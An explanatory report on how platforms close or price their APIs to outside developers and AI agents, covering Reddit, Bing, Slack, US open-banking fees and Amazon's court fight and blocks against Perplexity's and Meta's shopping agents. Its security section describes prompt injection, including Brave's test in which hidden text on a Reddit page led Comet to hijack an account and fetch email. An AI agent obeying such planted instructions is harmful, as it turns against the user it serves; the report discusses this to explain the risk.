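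Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, disputed the $20 million estimate and called the price reasonable. According to Fortune (2023), 98% of apps would keep free access because they made no money and stayed below a usage threshold. Reddit also exempted moderators' tools and some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. Thousands of Reddit's forums closed in protest that June. Apollo and another popular client, Reddit Is Fun, shut down at the end of the month.

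Huffman said Reddit was charging because it had been subsidising other businesses, and because AI companies were taking its users' conversations and sending little back, whereas search engines at least sent visitors (Michigan Public, 2023). The subsidy explains why Reddit charged, but not how much. Huffman put the infrastructure cost at about $10 million a year, and Apollo's bill alone would have been twice that. The difference makes more sense as compensation for advertising that Reddit could not show to Apollo's users, or as a price for the data itself.

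According to a transcript that Selig, Apollo's developer, published of a call with Reddit, he described the $20 million as the app's "opportunity cost" and suggested, mostly as a joke, that Reddit buy the app for half that amount. He also emailed Huffman to propose a compromise on the pricing, without success.

The second reason led to a new business in data licensing. Google agreed in early 2024 to license Reddit's data, reportedly for about $60 million a year, three times Apollo's projected bill. OpenAI signed its own agreement that May. Reddit has sued companies that did not pay. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had collected Reddit content more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, alleging that the scrapers had collected Reddit posts from Google's search results.

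An agent that looks things up occasionally could easily afford the published price. Making 20 calls to find which kettles Reddit users recommend would cost about half a cent. Apollo could not afford the price because its customers read Reddit all day through the API. The obstacle for agent providers is getting a licence from Reddit on acceptable terms.

### Bing

Small search engines and developers used Bing's search APIs because building an index of the web is expensive. DuckDuckGo, Brave and You.com were among the heaviest users, according to Techzine's *Microsoft pulls the plug on Bing Search APIs*. A program sent a query and got back a ranked list of links, titles and short extracts, which it could show to a person or pass to a language model.

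In May 2023 Microsoft raised the main price of its Bing Search API from $7 to $25 per 1,000 searches and set a rate starting at $28 for developers who combined the results with a language model, according to gHacks' *Attention! Bing Search API pricing skyrockets by up to 1000%*. Microsoft, which had recently added a chatbot to Bing, said the new prices reflected its investment in technology. Information Age's *How Bing API prices are disrupting search* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had also threatened to cut off two search engines if they used its index for their own chatbots.

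Microsoft announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close the Bing Search APIs on 11 August. Larger customers such as DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access (Thurrott, *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*, 2025). Others could turn to Brave, which had built its own index and already sold searches to AI companies including Perplexity and Mistral (ITC.ua, 2025).

Microsoft's recommended replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, cost $35 per 1,000 searches at the time, according to PPC Land (2025). A model running in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, decided whether to search, received extracts from Bing and wrote an answer. Developers got the answer with links to the sites it cited, but not the raw results, so they could not re-order the results or check which pages the model had received but not used. Microsoft also required apps to display the links exactly as supplied.

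Microsoft reversed part of this in 2026 with Web IQ, which it offered first to selected business customers and then, in November, to Azure customers generally. According to Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises*, Web IQ works with any company's model, over an ordinary API or MCP, and already supplies ChatGPT. In The AI Economy's *Microsoft Rebuilt Search for a Customer That Can't Click*, a Microsoft executive said the retired API had been designed for people and returned results in the style of a search page.

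| Interface | Price per 1,000 web searches | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Search API, main plan, before May 2023 | $7 | Ranked links and extracts |
| The same API, from May 2023 | $25, or from $28 with a language model | Ranked links and extracts |
| Grounding with Bing, 2025 | $35, cut to $14 by June 2026 | A finished answer with citations |
| Web IQ, November 2026 | $7 | Passages and links, for any model |

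The price is back where it was in early 2023, but access comes with more conditions. Microsoft's October 2026 terms require developers to register each application, which Microsoft can refuse at its discretion. Developers may display no more than 200 characters from a single source, must delete the search content when the task ends, and may keep the model's summaries in a user's chat history for 30 days. They may not use the content to train or improve a model, or to build a competing service. The old API's terms for language models also banned training.

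Developers must also tell Microsoft, within 15 minutes of each response, which results the application used and which ones the user acted on, unless Microsoft grants a waiver. Judge Mehta found in the Google case that records of this kind help a search engine improve and that rivals without them fall behind. With Web IQ, Microsoft can collect these records from other companies' agents and charge those companies for the searches. Jordi Ribas, who runs search at Microsoft, expected agents to make more searches than people by the end of 2026, according to DigitalToday, so the records could be very valuable.

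### Limits in business software

Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, made a similar change in May 2025. It barred outside companies from copying its customers' messages in bulk through the API or using them to train language models. It also gave commercial apps distributed outside its marketplace a much lower limit of one request a minute, with up to 15 messages per request. Apps that customers built for their own use kept the higher limits.

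Slack said the change was meant to protect customers' data, which is reasonable, because a permanent copy of a company's private messages is an obvious target for thieves. The change also hurt companies such as Glean, whose product searches a customer's documents and messages together and competes with Salesforce's own AI tools. Slack later offered AI apps an interface that searches messages on request but, as with Web IQ, does not let an agent's provider build a lasting index of its own.

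### Do platforms open, gain dependants and then close?

Developers often describe these closures as part of a strategy in which the owner opens an interface to attract outside apps, benefits from the users they bring, and shuts the apps out once it no longer needs them. The FTC made this argument against Facebook in its amended complaint, alleging that open access had helped Facebook grow and increase its advertising profits before the company used its API rules against rivals.

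Facebook and Twitter fit this description best, since both wrote rules against apps that copied their main product. The evidence shows that they used their power over those who depended on them, but not that they planned to from the beginning. Reddit waited about 15 years to charge, and did so only once AI companies had made its archive valuable. Microsoft was already charging for Bing's API before the 2023 price increase, and it reopened its index to outside developers 15 months after closing the old interface.

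Privacy can justify closing an interface even when the owner also has other motives. Facebook was right to stop a quiz from collecting data about people who had never taken it. The exceptions and the Vine email count against Facebook because they followed commercial relationships more closely than risks to users. An owner that acts for privacy should be able to apply the same limit to partners, rivals and its own products.

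Serving automated visitors also costs platforms money, but closing an API doesn't stop them. A scraper that never asked permission can keep reading the public pages, while an app like Apollo, which identified itself and followed the rules, is charged. This is one reason Reddit needed lawsuits as well as API fees.

Many interfaces have stayed open. Stripe, the payments company, earns a fee when an outside developer's software takes a payment, so it gains from every new app. Wikipedia, which depends on donations rather than advertising, still has a free API. Since 2021 its parent organisation has also sold a faster service to companies that use its content heavily. Email has no single owner who could shut out rival programs. The API closures are well known because they ended badly for somebody, so they can't show how often APIs close.

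The apps that lost most in these cases did a job the platform's owner wanted to do itself. Tweetbot and Apollo replaced the screens on which Twitter and Reddit sold advertising, and Circle and Vine competed for Facebook's users. Business analytics tools mostly did neither, and Twitter encouraged them. A shopping agent fits this pattern only partly, because it brings a shop sales but may skip the sponsored listings. A general assistant is more at risk of losing access when the service's owner has its own assistant, as Meta did when it barred rival assistants from WhatsApp.

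The companies gave widely varying notice to those who depended on their interfaces. Facebook gave apps a year to stop relying on friends' data, Microsoft gave Bing's customers three months, and the Reddit app Apollo had about a month to prepare for Reddit's new price. X cut off Twitter's last independent clients several days before changing its published rules to forbid them.

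## Bank data: a legal right to an interface and the dispute over its price

Facebook and Reddit could close their APIs or charge for them because no law gave outside developers a right to use them. Bank accounts are an exception. In Britain and the European Union, and on paper in the United States, customers can tell their bank to share account data with another company, and the bank must provide an interface for it. Open banking, as this is known, is the best-tested example of a legal right that AI agents might one day rely on. In the US, the main dispute is over who pays for the interface.

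### From passwords to bank APIs

The budgeting apps of the 2000s needed their customers' bank transactions, but few banks had an API that supplied them, so the apps asked customers for their online banking passwords. An aggregator, a company that connects many apps to many banks, logged in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the page. This practice, called screen scraping, resembles the way an AI agent operates a website through its screen, except that a scraper follows fixed instructions for each bank's site and breaks when the bank redesigns the site.

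Anyone with a customer's bank password can do whatever the customer can, including send money. Customers couldn't limit an app to one account, and the only sure way to shut it out was to change the password, which shut out every other app too. When a login came from an unfamiliar computer, the bank had to guess whether it was a budgeting app or a thief.

With an API, the app sends the customer to the bank's own login page. The customer signs in there and chooses which accounts to share, and the bank gives the app a token, a digital key that works only for those accounts. The customer can cancel one app's token without affecting the others. The bank also gains some control, because it knows which company is requesting data and how often, and can charge it. American banks have been moving to this method, but scraping was still common in June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open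 Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026).

### Free access in Britain and the EU

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2016 that the big banks did not have to work hard for their customers, only about 3% of whom switched banks in a year. It ordered the nine largest current-account providers to build and pay for APIs that followed a common standard. The APIs opened in January 2018, the same month an EU law called PSD2 began to apply similar duties to banks across Europe.

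Under PSD2, a company needs a financial regulator's approval and the customer's consent to access the customer's bank data. The bank can't also require a contract, so it can't impose a fee for the access the law requires, although it may sell extra services. The right covers payments as well as data, so an approved company can start a transfer from the customer's account. The customer normally confirms the transfer with the bank by a code or fingerprint.

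Later technical rules tried to prevent banks from offering a bad interface. The API has to be as reliable as the bank's own online service, and the bank must publish reliability figures for both. Unless a regulator grants an exemption, the bank must let approved companies use the customer website when the API fails. An app can fetch data as often as the customer asks, but only four times a day in the background unless the bank agrees to more.

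### The American right

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products but has no provision on who pays. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule to implement this right in October 2024. Digital Transactions reported at the time that banks and card issuers would have to give companies authorised by the customer free access to balances, transactions, upcoming bills and the details needed to start a payment. The data would have to be as accurate as the bank's internal records, and banks would have to publish how reliably their interfaces worked, according to FinTech Global's *CFPB rethink leaves open banking compliance in limbo* (2026).

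The American rule gave a third party the information needed to start a payment but left the payment itself to other rules, which made it narrower than the European law in one way that matters for agents.

Banks sued within hours, objecting to the ban on fees among other things. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB took the banks' side and asked a federal court in Kentucky to throw out its own rule as "unlawful", according to Payments Dive. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* describes this as the opportunity for JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, to start charging for data access.

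### JPMorgan's price list

In July 2025 JPMorgan sent price sheets to the aggregators. The fees would total hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher rates for companies that handle payments, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). JPMorgan said it received 1.89 billion API requests in a single month and that only 13% were tied to direct customer activity, according to PCBB (2026), which serves community banks. Apps and aggregators made the other requests, about 1.64 billion, in the background.

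One version of the price list would have cost Plaid, the best-known aggregator, up to $300 million a year, according to a Forbes estimate in FinTech Weekly's *JPMorgan to Charge Fintech Aggregators for Data Access Amid Rising API Volume*. JPMorgan did not publish a price per request, but these figures give a rough minimum. Suppose Plaid had made every one of those requests, month after month:

1.89 billion × 12 = 22.7 billion requests a year

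$300 million ÷ 22.7 billion = about 1.3 cents a request

At least a dozen other aggregators shared that traffic, so Plaid's average under that version would have been higher. Even 1.3 cents a call is more than 50 times what Reddit charged Apollo. At that price, an app that checked a customer's account every hour would owe about $9.50 a month for that customer, and one that kept to Europe's limit of four background checks a day would owe about $1.60. Many budgeting apps are free or cost a few dollars a month.

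Fintechs, the technology companies that offer financial services, objected strongly. Arjun Sethi, co-chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), "This is not a technical innovation. It is a toll." Sethi expected a bank that earned money from data to restrict access to the data and sell it at a profit.

In September, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for customer data. Both companies confirmed the fees but would not disclose the amounts, according to Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025). By November JPMorgan also had contracts with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which together with Plaid accounted for more than 95% of data requests. eMarketer's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* reported that the aggregators had negotiated lower prices and won small concessions, and that Plaid would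 not pass the cost on to customers. A JPMorgan spokesman told CNBC that "the free market worked," as quoted in Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025).

The deals kept customers' apps running, and the first price was evidently not final. But the market was unusual because an aggregator can get a Chase customer's account data only from Chase, whereas a developer who disliked Bing's new prices could buy searches from Brave. The aggregators also had to bargain while the rule that would have made access free was becoming less likely to take effect.

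### A rule that nobody can rely on

After fintech and cryptocurrency companies complained about JPMorgan's fees, some of them through advocates close to the White House, the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule instead of abandoning it. In August 2025 it asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative", whether banks may charge fees, and how to protect security and privacy. The questions on fees included whether to cap them or limit them to cost recovery, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*.

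The Kentucky court barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule in the meantime. Judge Danny Reeves found that the rule probably exceeded the bureau's authority. The first deadline, for the largest banks, would have been 30 June 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule*.

The CFPB first planned to issue a replacement rule without the usual public comment because it expected to run out of money. It returned to the slower procedure after losing a court fight over its funding and receiving $145 million, according to Bloomberg's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). By June 2026, it reportedly intended to let banks charge for requests after a certain number of free ones. In early August, it sent a proposal to the White House for review without publishing the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB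 Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the fintechs to sue, depending on how the fees work.

The number of free requests could matter more than the price. Four a day for each customer would cover most budgeting apps, but a service that warns of overdrafts could not run for free on four a month.

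Other lawmakers may act first. A New York bill would ban data fees, cover every consumer financial product and small-business accounts, and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, although federal banking law might override the fee ban. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, and would bar banks from blocking it for customers who didn't. That would limit what a bank could charge for its API, since an aggregator could go back to scraping with customers' passwords if the price got too high, but customers would bear the security risk.

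### Cost recovery or a toll

Banks have to pay to build the interface, keep it secure and answer billions of requests, most of which are not prompted by a customer at the time. A fee gives aggregators a reason to send requests less often. The Consumer Bankers Association argues that aggregators should not count as the consumer's representatives, because they have a business relationship with the consumer, often to make money from the data, and owe the consumer no duty of loyalty. Banks also worry about fraud, because when a thief takes money using account details from a poorly secured app, the customer goes to the bank for a refund.

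FDATA, a trade body for aggregators and fintechs, responds that the law grants access "upon request", and that fees would turn "a statutory right into a paid privilege" and entrench the largest banks. Background requests can also be useful, since an app can't warn a customer about an overdraft at night unless it checks the balance while they are asleep.

The argument over competition depends on what the fee is for. JPMorgan earns money when people pay with its credit cards, and some of the companies that would pay the highest data fees help shoppers pay directly from a bank account instead. Payments carry more fraud risk than budgeting charts, which could justify a higher rate, but that rate would also fall hardest on the bank's closest rivals. If a rival can't earn enough to cover the fee, charging it has the same effect as refusing access, which is how the European Commission came to see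 WhatsApp's charge for competing assistants. Outsiders can't tell whether fraud risk or competition explains JPMorgan's fees, because the contracts are secret.

A published price tied to cost would address most of the banks' arguments without letting them influence which rivals survive. The European Commission chose that approach for Google's search data. A cap on background requests, as in Europe, is even simpler and requires no cost estimates.

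### What free access did in Britain

British banks have supplied data for free since 2018, and use has kept growing. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the common standard, counted 10 million users in mid-2024 and more than 15 million a year later. Small businesses use open banking to link their accounts to bookkeeping software, and people use it to pay tax bills or top up savings.

The large British banks' APIs were unreliable at first but have since averaged above 99% availability, although the banks can't charge for access. Even 99.5% availability allows more than three and a half hours of downtime a month, and in 2023 regulators listed reliability among the improvements the banks had to make. The EU let banks choose among standards, and aggregators there complained for years about poor interfaces. A right to free access therefore requires someone to check the interfaces' quality, since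 a bank that can't charge for an interface has little reason to make it good.

Open banking's effect on competition is harder to establish. The Financial Conduct Authority found that digital banks' share of personal current accounts rose from about 1% in 2018 to about 8% in 2021, but those banks also had good apps and heavy publicity, and most of their customers could have joined without open banking.

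Britain also offers a rough comparison between free and priced access. In 2021 the CMA told the nine banks to support, at no charge, a kind of repeat payment that moves money between a customer's own accounts. The customer sets limits once, and an app can then make transfers within them. The industry had to agree on a price for using the same method to pay shops or utility companies, and it spent years negotiating. Questions about refunds and liability also contributed to the delay. The method would suit AI agents well because the bank enforces the spending limit whatever the agent decides.

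### AI agents at the bank

One of the four topics in the CFPB's 2025 notice, consumers' representatives, could determine how the rules treat AI agents, though agents were not a topic themselves. The bureau asked whether a representative should have to be a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put the consumer first. An agent provider that earned a commission on its agent's purchases would find that requirement hard to meet.

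On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not give outside agents unrestricted access to customers' accounts (Faridi, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, 2026). The agents may not pay bills or move money. Within a week, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, although outside agents could still view accounts (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Mills (*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, 2026) named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk from unvetted agents.

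The security argument is stronger against agents than it was against budgeting apps, because an agent acts on what it reads, while a scraper only copies figures. Hidden instructions on a web page might get an agent to send money to a stranger. Giving an agent a password also raises the question of whether its access breaks anti-hacking law, which Amazon has taken to court over shopping agents. Agents can get data more safely through a service such as Plaid. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that since August 2026, the customer-service agents Sierra builds for companies have been able to ask a customer mid-conversation for permission to connect a bank account through Plaid. These agents work for the company, such as a lender, not for the customer.

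Section 1033 is a right to data, so it would not help an agent move money. In Europe, an approved company has a right to start payments. The agent provider would need that approval or a partner that has it, and the customer would usually have to confirm each transfer.

Shopping agents can mostly avoid the banks' restriction. Muse, for example, pays through the wallet Link, so it doesn't need to log in to the bank. The restriction matters more for bills, transfers and savings. An agent that moved idle money every night to whichever bank paid the most interest would be good for its user but expensive for a large bank that pays almost nothing on deposits. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks already let agents in, so a customer who wants such an agent can change bank. If Americans switch as rarely as the British did in 2016, this is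 little threat to JPMorgan for now.

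## Amazon's blocking of Perplexity's and Meta's shopping agents

American bank customers have a disputed right to share their account data with an outside company, but shoppers have no equivalent right to send an AI agent into an online store. Retailers may therefore try to block agents, and agent providers may try to get around the blocks. Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, spent nearly two years trying to keep out Perplexity, a start-up that makes an answer engine and a web browser. Amazon asked the courts to treat Perplexity's persistence as hacking and won a court order, but an appeals court threw it out in August 2026. The following month, Amazon used technical means to block Meta's agent, Muse.

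### Perplexity's disguised browser

The dispute began with a Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro, which placed Amazon orders for subscribers through a few accounts that Perplexity ran. Amazon objected on 19 November 2024, according to PPC Land. It worried, among other things, that customers would struggle to return goods bought through someone else's account. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies had settled terms.

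Perplexity later released Comet, a browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Customers log in to their own Amazon accounts in Comet and tell the Assistant what to find or buy. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Comet's string named Google Chrome, so Amazon could not use it to distinguish the Assistant from a person shopping in Chrome.

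On 4 August 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to make its Comet agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got round the block. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued the next day. In its complaint, Amazon argued that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

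It is less unusual for a browser to identify itself as Chrome than the complaint suggests. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Vivaldi and Brave therefore often use Chrome's user-agent string, which itself contains the names of older rivals. This explains why Perplexity first used Chrome's string, but not why it continued after Amazon asked it to stop.

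A more likely reason is that an agent would have lost access by identifying itself. Amazon's terms required agents to identify themselves and also confined them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Under those terms, Comet could not have logged in to buy anything if it had identified itself. Amazon said in a public statement that November that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to "remove Amazon from the Comet experience", which is much more than asking for the agent to be identified.

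Perplexity argued that Comet needed no separate permission because it acted for the customer, with the customer's consent. "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user," it wrote, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Amazon compared Comet with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work openly and respect the decision of a restaurant or airline not to take part. Each comparison partly fits. Comet uses the customer's own account, as a human assistant might, but one company operates the model behind every customer's assistant and could favour some shops over others.

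### The injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is a 1986 criminal law that also lets victims sue. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and had obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

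Courts had been reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access certain information don't break the law by accessing it for an improper reason. In *hiQ* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the law does not forbid collecting data from public web pages. Neither case settled Amazon's complaint, which concerned password-protected accounts.

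Amazon's best precedent was *Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that accessed its users' Facebook accounts with their permission. It continued after Facebook sent a warning letter and put up a block, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. Perplexity had also received warnings and evaded a block.

Judge Maxine Chesney called Amazon's case a close question but granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon accounts and required it to destroy the customer data they had collected there. Perplexity had argued that it would lose users and its early lead in AI shopping under an injunction, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for a week, and on 17 March, before it took effect,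 two Ninth Circuit judges suspended it while the appeal went ahead (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026)).

### Who "accesses" the shop

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Chesney had focused on whose permission counts, but the panel first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. It read "access" to mean entering a computer system.

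The answer depended on the path that messages take, which Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, sets out from the opinion. Suppose a customer tells Comet to buy a kettle on Amazon:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instruction.
3. Perplexity's servers choose the next step, such as clicking on a kettle, and send it back to the customer's computer.
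4. The browser clicks, which sends a new request from the customer's computer to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never exchange a message with Amazon's. The judges concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly.

Amazon argued that Perplexity had accessed its computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" as a person, which can be a company. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, they wrote that however advanced the Assistant was, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They therefore treated the customer using the Assistant as the one accessing Amazon.

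The panel distinguished Comet from Power Ventures, which had lost its case, because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, whereas Comet's requests came from the customer's machine. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the *Power Ventures* court focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The panel found a closer parallel in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. Comet's Assistant does more than collect data, but it too works from the user's machine.

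Perplexity also benefited from the CFAA being a criminal statute, because under the rule of lenity courts resolve doubts about such statutes in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon without authorisation, customers who asked it to shop there might be committing a crime by helping, and the judges did not think Congress had intended that. The California law defines access more broadly, to include causing access, but the panel again held that the customer was the relevant person.

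Amazon also needed to show that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. It argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product. The judges found this argument weak and abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

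The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, thinks the court got both the law and the technology right. EFF argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Amazon's lawyer had argued at the hearing that the customer can't be acting alone, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity.

Educated Guesswork gives reasons to doubt both arguments. Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, so that the agent would keep shopping even if its connection to Perplexity were cut, but Amazon would be unlikely to object any less. A company could also send commands to a browser on someone's computer without being asked, and the traffic would still come from that person's address. The source of the traffic is therefore a poor guide to who is in control. But a court can establish the source from the product's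 design, whereas to measure control it would have to examine the provider's hidden instructions, its software updates and how much each customer decided.

### What the court left open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Their ruling covers only what access means for this product, based on the evidence at a preliminary stage. They left room for a different result if an agent acts more independently or if its provider's servers contact a shop directly. They also did not decide whether a customer's permission can override a shop's refusal, because they found that Perplexity did not access the shop.

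The case went back to Chesney's court, where Amazon can pursue other theories, including breach of contract. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through the terms its customers accept. LinkedIn lost to the data company hiQ over the CFAA but later won on its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on hiQ's scraping. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity interfered with its servers, induced customers to break their contracts, or violated copyright law's rules against circumvention by evading a technical block. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to ban automated agents explicitly in their terms and keep records of blocks and evasions for future claims.

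Contract claims shift some of the risk to customers, who accepted the terms. In comments appended to McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. Suing shoppers would be bad publicity, but Amazon could suspend their accounts, which might hold years of orders, subscriptions and purchased films. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat a company that made software for buying up seats, even though ticket brokers were the ones using it. Perplexity could therefore still lose under another law.

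On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had damaged site owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

### Amazon blocks Muse

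Ten days later, news broke that Amazon had blocked Muse. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from its agent, and Meta had declined. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). The August ruling did not prevent the block, because it decided only that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken anti-hacking law. It does not require shops to serve agents they can recognise.

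Muse is probably easier to recognise than Comet because it runs on a machine in Meta's cloud. Its requests should come from Meta's network unless Meta routes them through another one, while Comet's come from the customer's connection. This difference also weakens Meta's legal position, since Cooley warns that agents carry a greater risk under the CFAA when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Meta could reply that each machine serves one person and shops only on that person's instructions. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on that arrangement.

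Meta's design answers some of Amazon's security concerns. Meta told PPC Land that one user's agent can't reach another user's machine and that Muse's model can't see passwords. But by default, Meta may use people's queries to its models, though users can turn this off, according to Axios. Meta was also working on a version that would hide the user's workspace from the company, and planned to release it by the end of 2026. Until people use such a version, Amazon has some reason to worry that Meta, a large advertising company, will learn what Amazon's customers search for and buy.

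Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too (TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026)). By November 2025, it had already restricted several of OpenAI's bots, including the one that fetches live pages for ChatGPT users, through robots.txt, a file of access rules that bots can ignore. It had set similar rules for bots tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity, according to Modern Retail (2025). Unlike these rules, the Muse block denies the agent access.

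The block began about ten weeks before Black Friday, the start of the busiest American shopping season. The injunction against Comet had been lifted by then, but Comet still had to get past any technical barriers Amazon put up. A Muse user who asks for a particular Amazon product will soon learn that the agent can't buy it. A user who asks for a good kettle may get one from another shop and never learn that Amazon's was cheaper. Gating can therefore be as hard to notice as steering, unless the agent tells the user which shops it couldn't check.

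### Security and mistakes

Amazon's security case rests mainly on prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack an agent. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text and can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the page's content. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a job applicant who puts an instruction in their CV to rate it ten out of ten. On Amazon, an outside seller could hide an instruction in a product photo to choose that product. An attacker might also use a page on another site to take over the browser and place orders from the customer's account.

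The browser company Brave showed in testing that an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account and obtain email from Gmail when the user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions. Kaba's letter cites similar findings. It also cites Perplexity's terms, which Amazon said allowed Perplexity to collect passwords and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity said it stored login details only on the user's device (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

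Even so, Educated Guesswork argues that prompt injection alone is unlikely to explain the lawsuit. Ordinary browsers regularly have serious flaws, and Amazon doesn't sue every company that is slow to fix one. A thief also has easier ways to defraud an Amazon customer, such as using a stolen card. But an agent that can buy things gives attackers a new target, and Amazon would have to handle many of the resulting refunds. If Amazon could identify agents, it could more easily investigate an attack or suspend one faulty version without blocking every customer who uses the product.

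Amazon also says agents shop badly. Kaba wrote that Comet might miss the best price or delivery method, and that it did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* tested Muse on three errands, including reordering toilet paper on Amazon, and Muse struggled with all of them. PYMNTS attributed this more to the accounts and permissions Muse needed before it could start than to the model's reasoning. Three errands are a small test, and many of the obstacles would shrink if shops gave agents an interface designed for them.

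Bad purchases are a weak reason to block a shopping agent, because customers can judge them for themselves and stop using the agent. Security is a better reason, because customers can't see the risk and the damage may fall on other people.

### Advertising and the customer relationship

Perplexity argued in a court filing, quoted by RetailWire, that Amazon's real concern was money, because "AI agents don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" and sellers can't talk them into buying extras. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, nearly a tenth of its total revenue. Much of this comes from sponsored products, for which sellers pay Amazon for each click.

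Shopping agents threaten Amazon's advertising income in two ways. An agent can skip the sponsored listings and choose the product that best fits the request. It can also open all the sponsored listings to compare them, in which case sellers pay for clicks by software that may never buy, and offer less for later clicks. Amazon could in principle charge separately for agents' clicks, but only if it knew which visitors were agents. Its demand that agents identify themselves therefore protects its advertising business as well as its customers.

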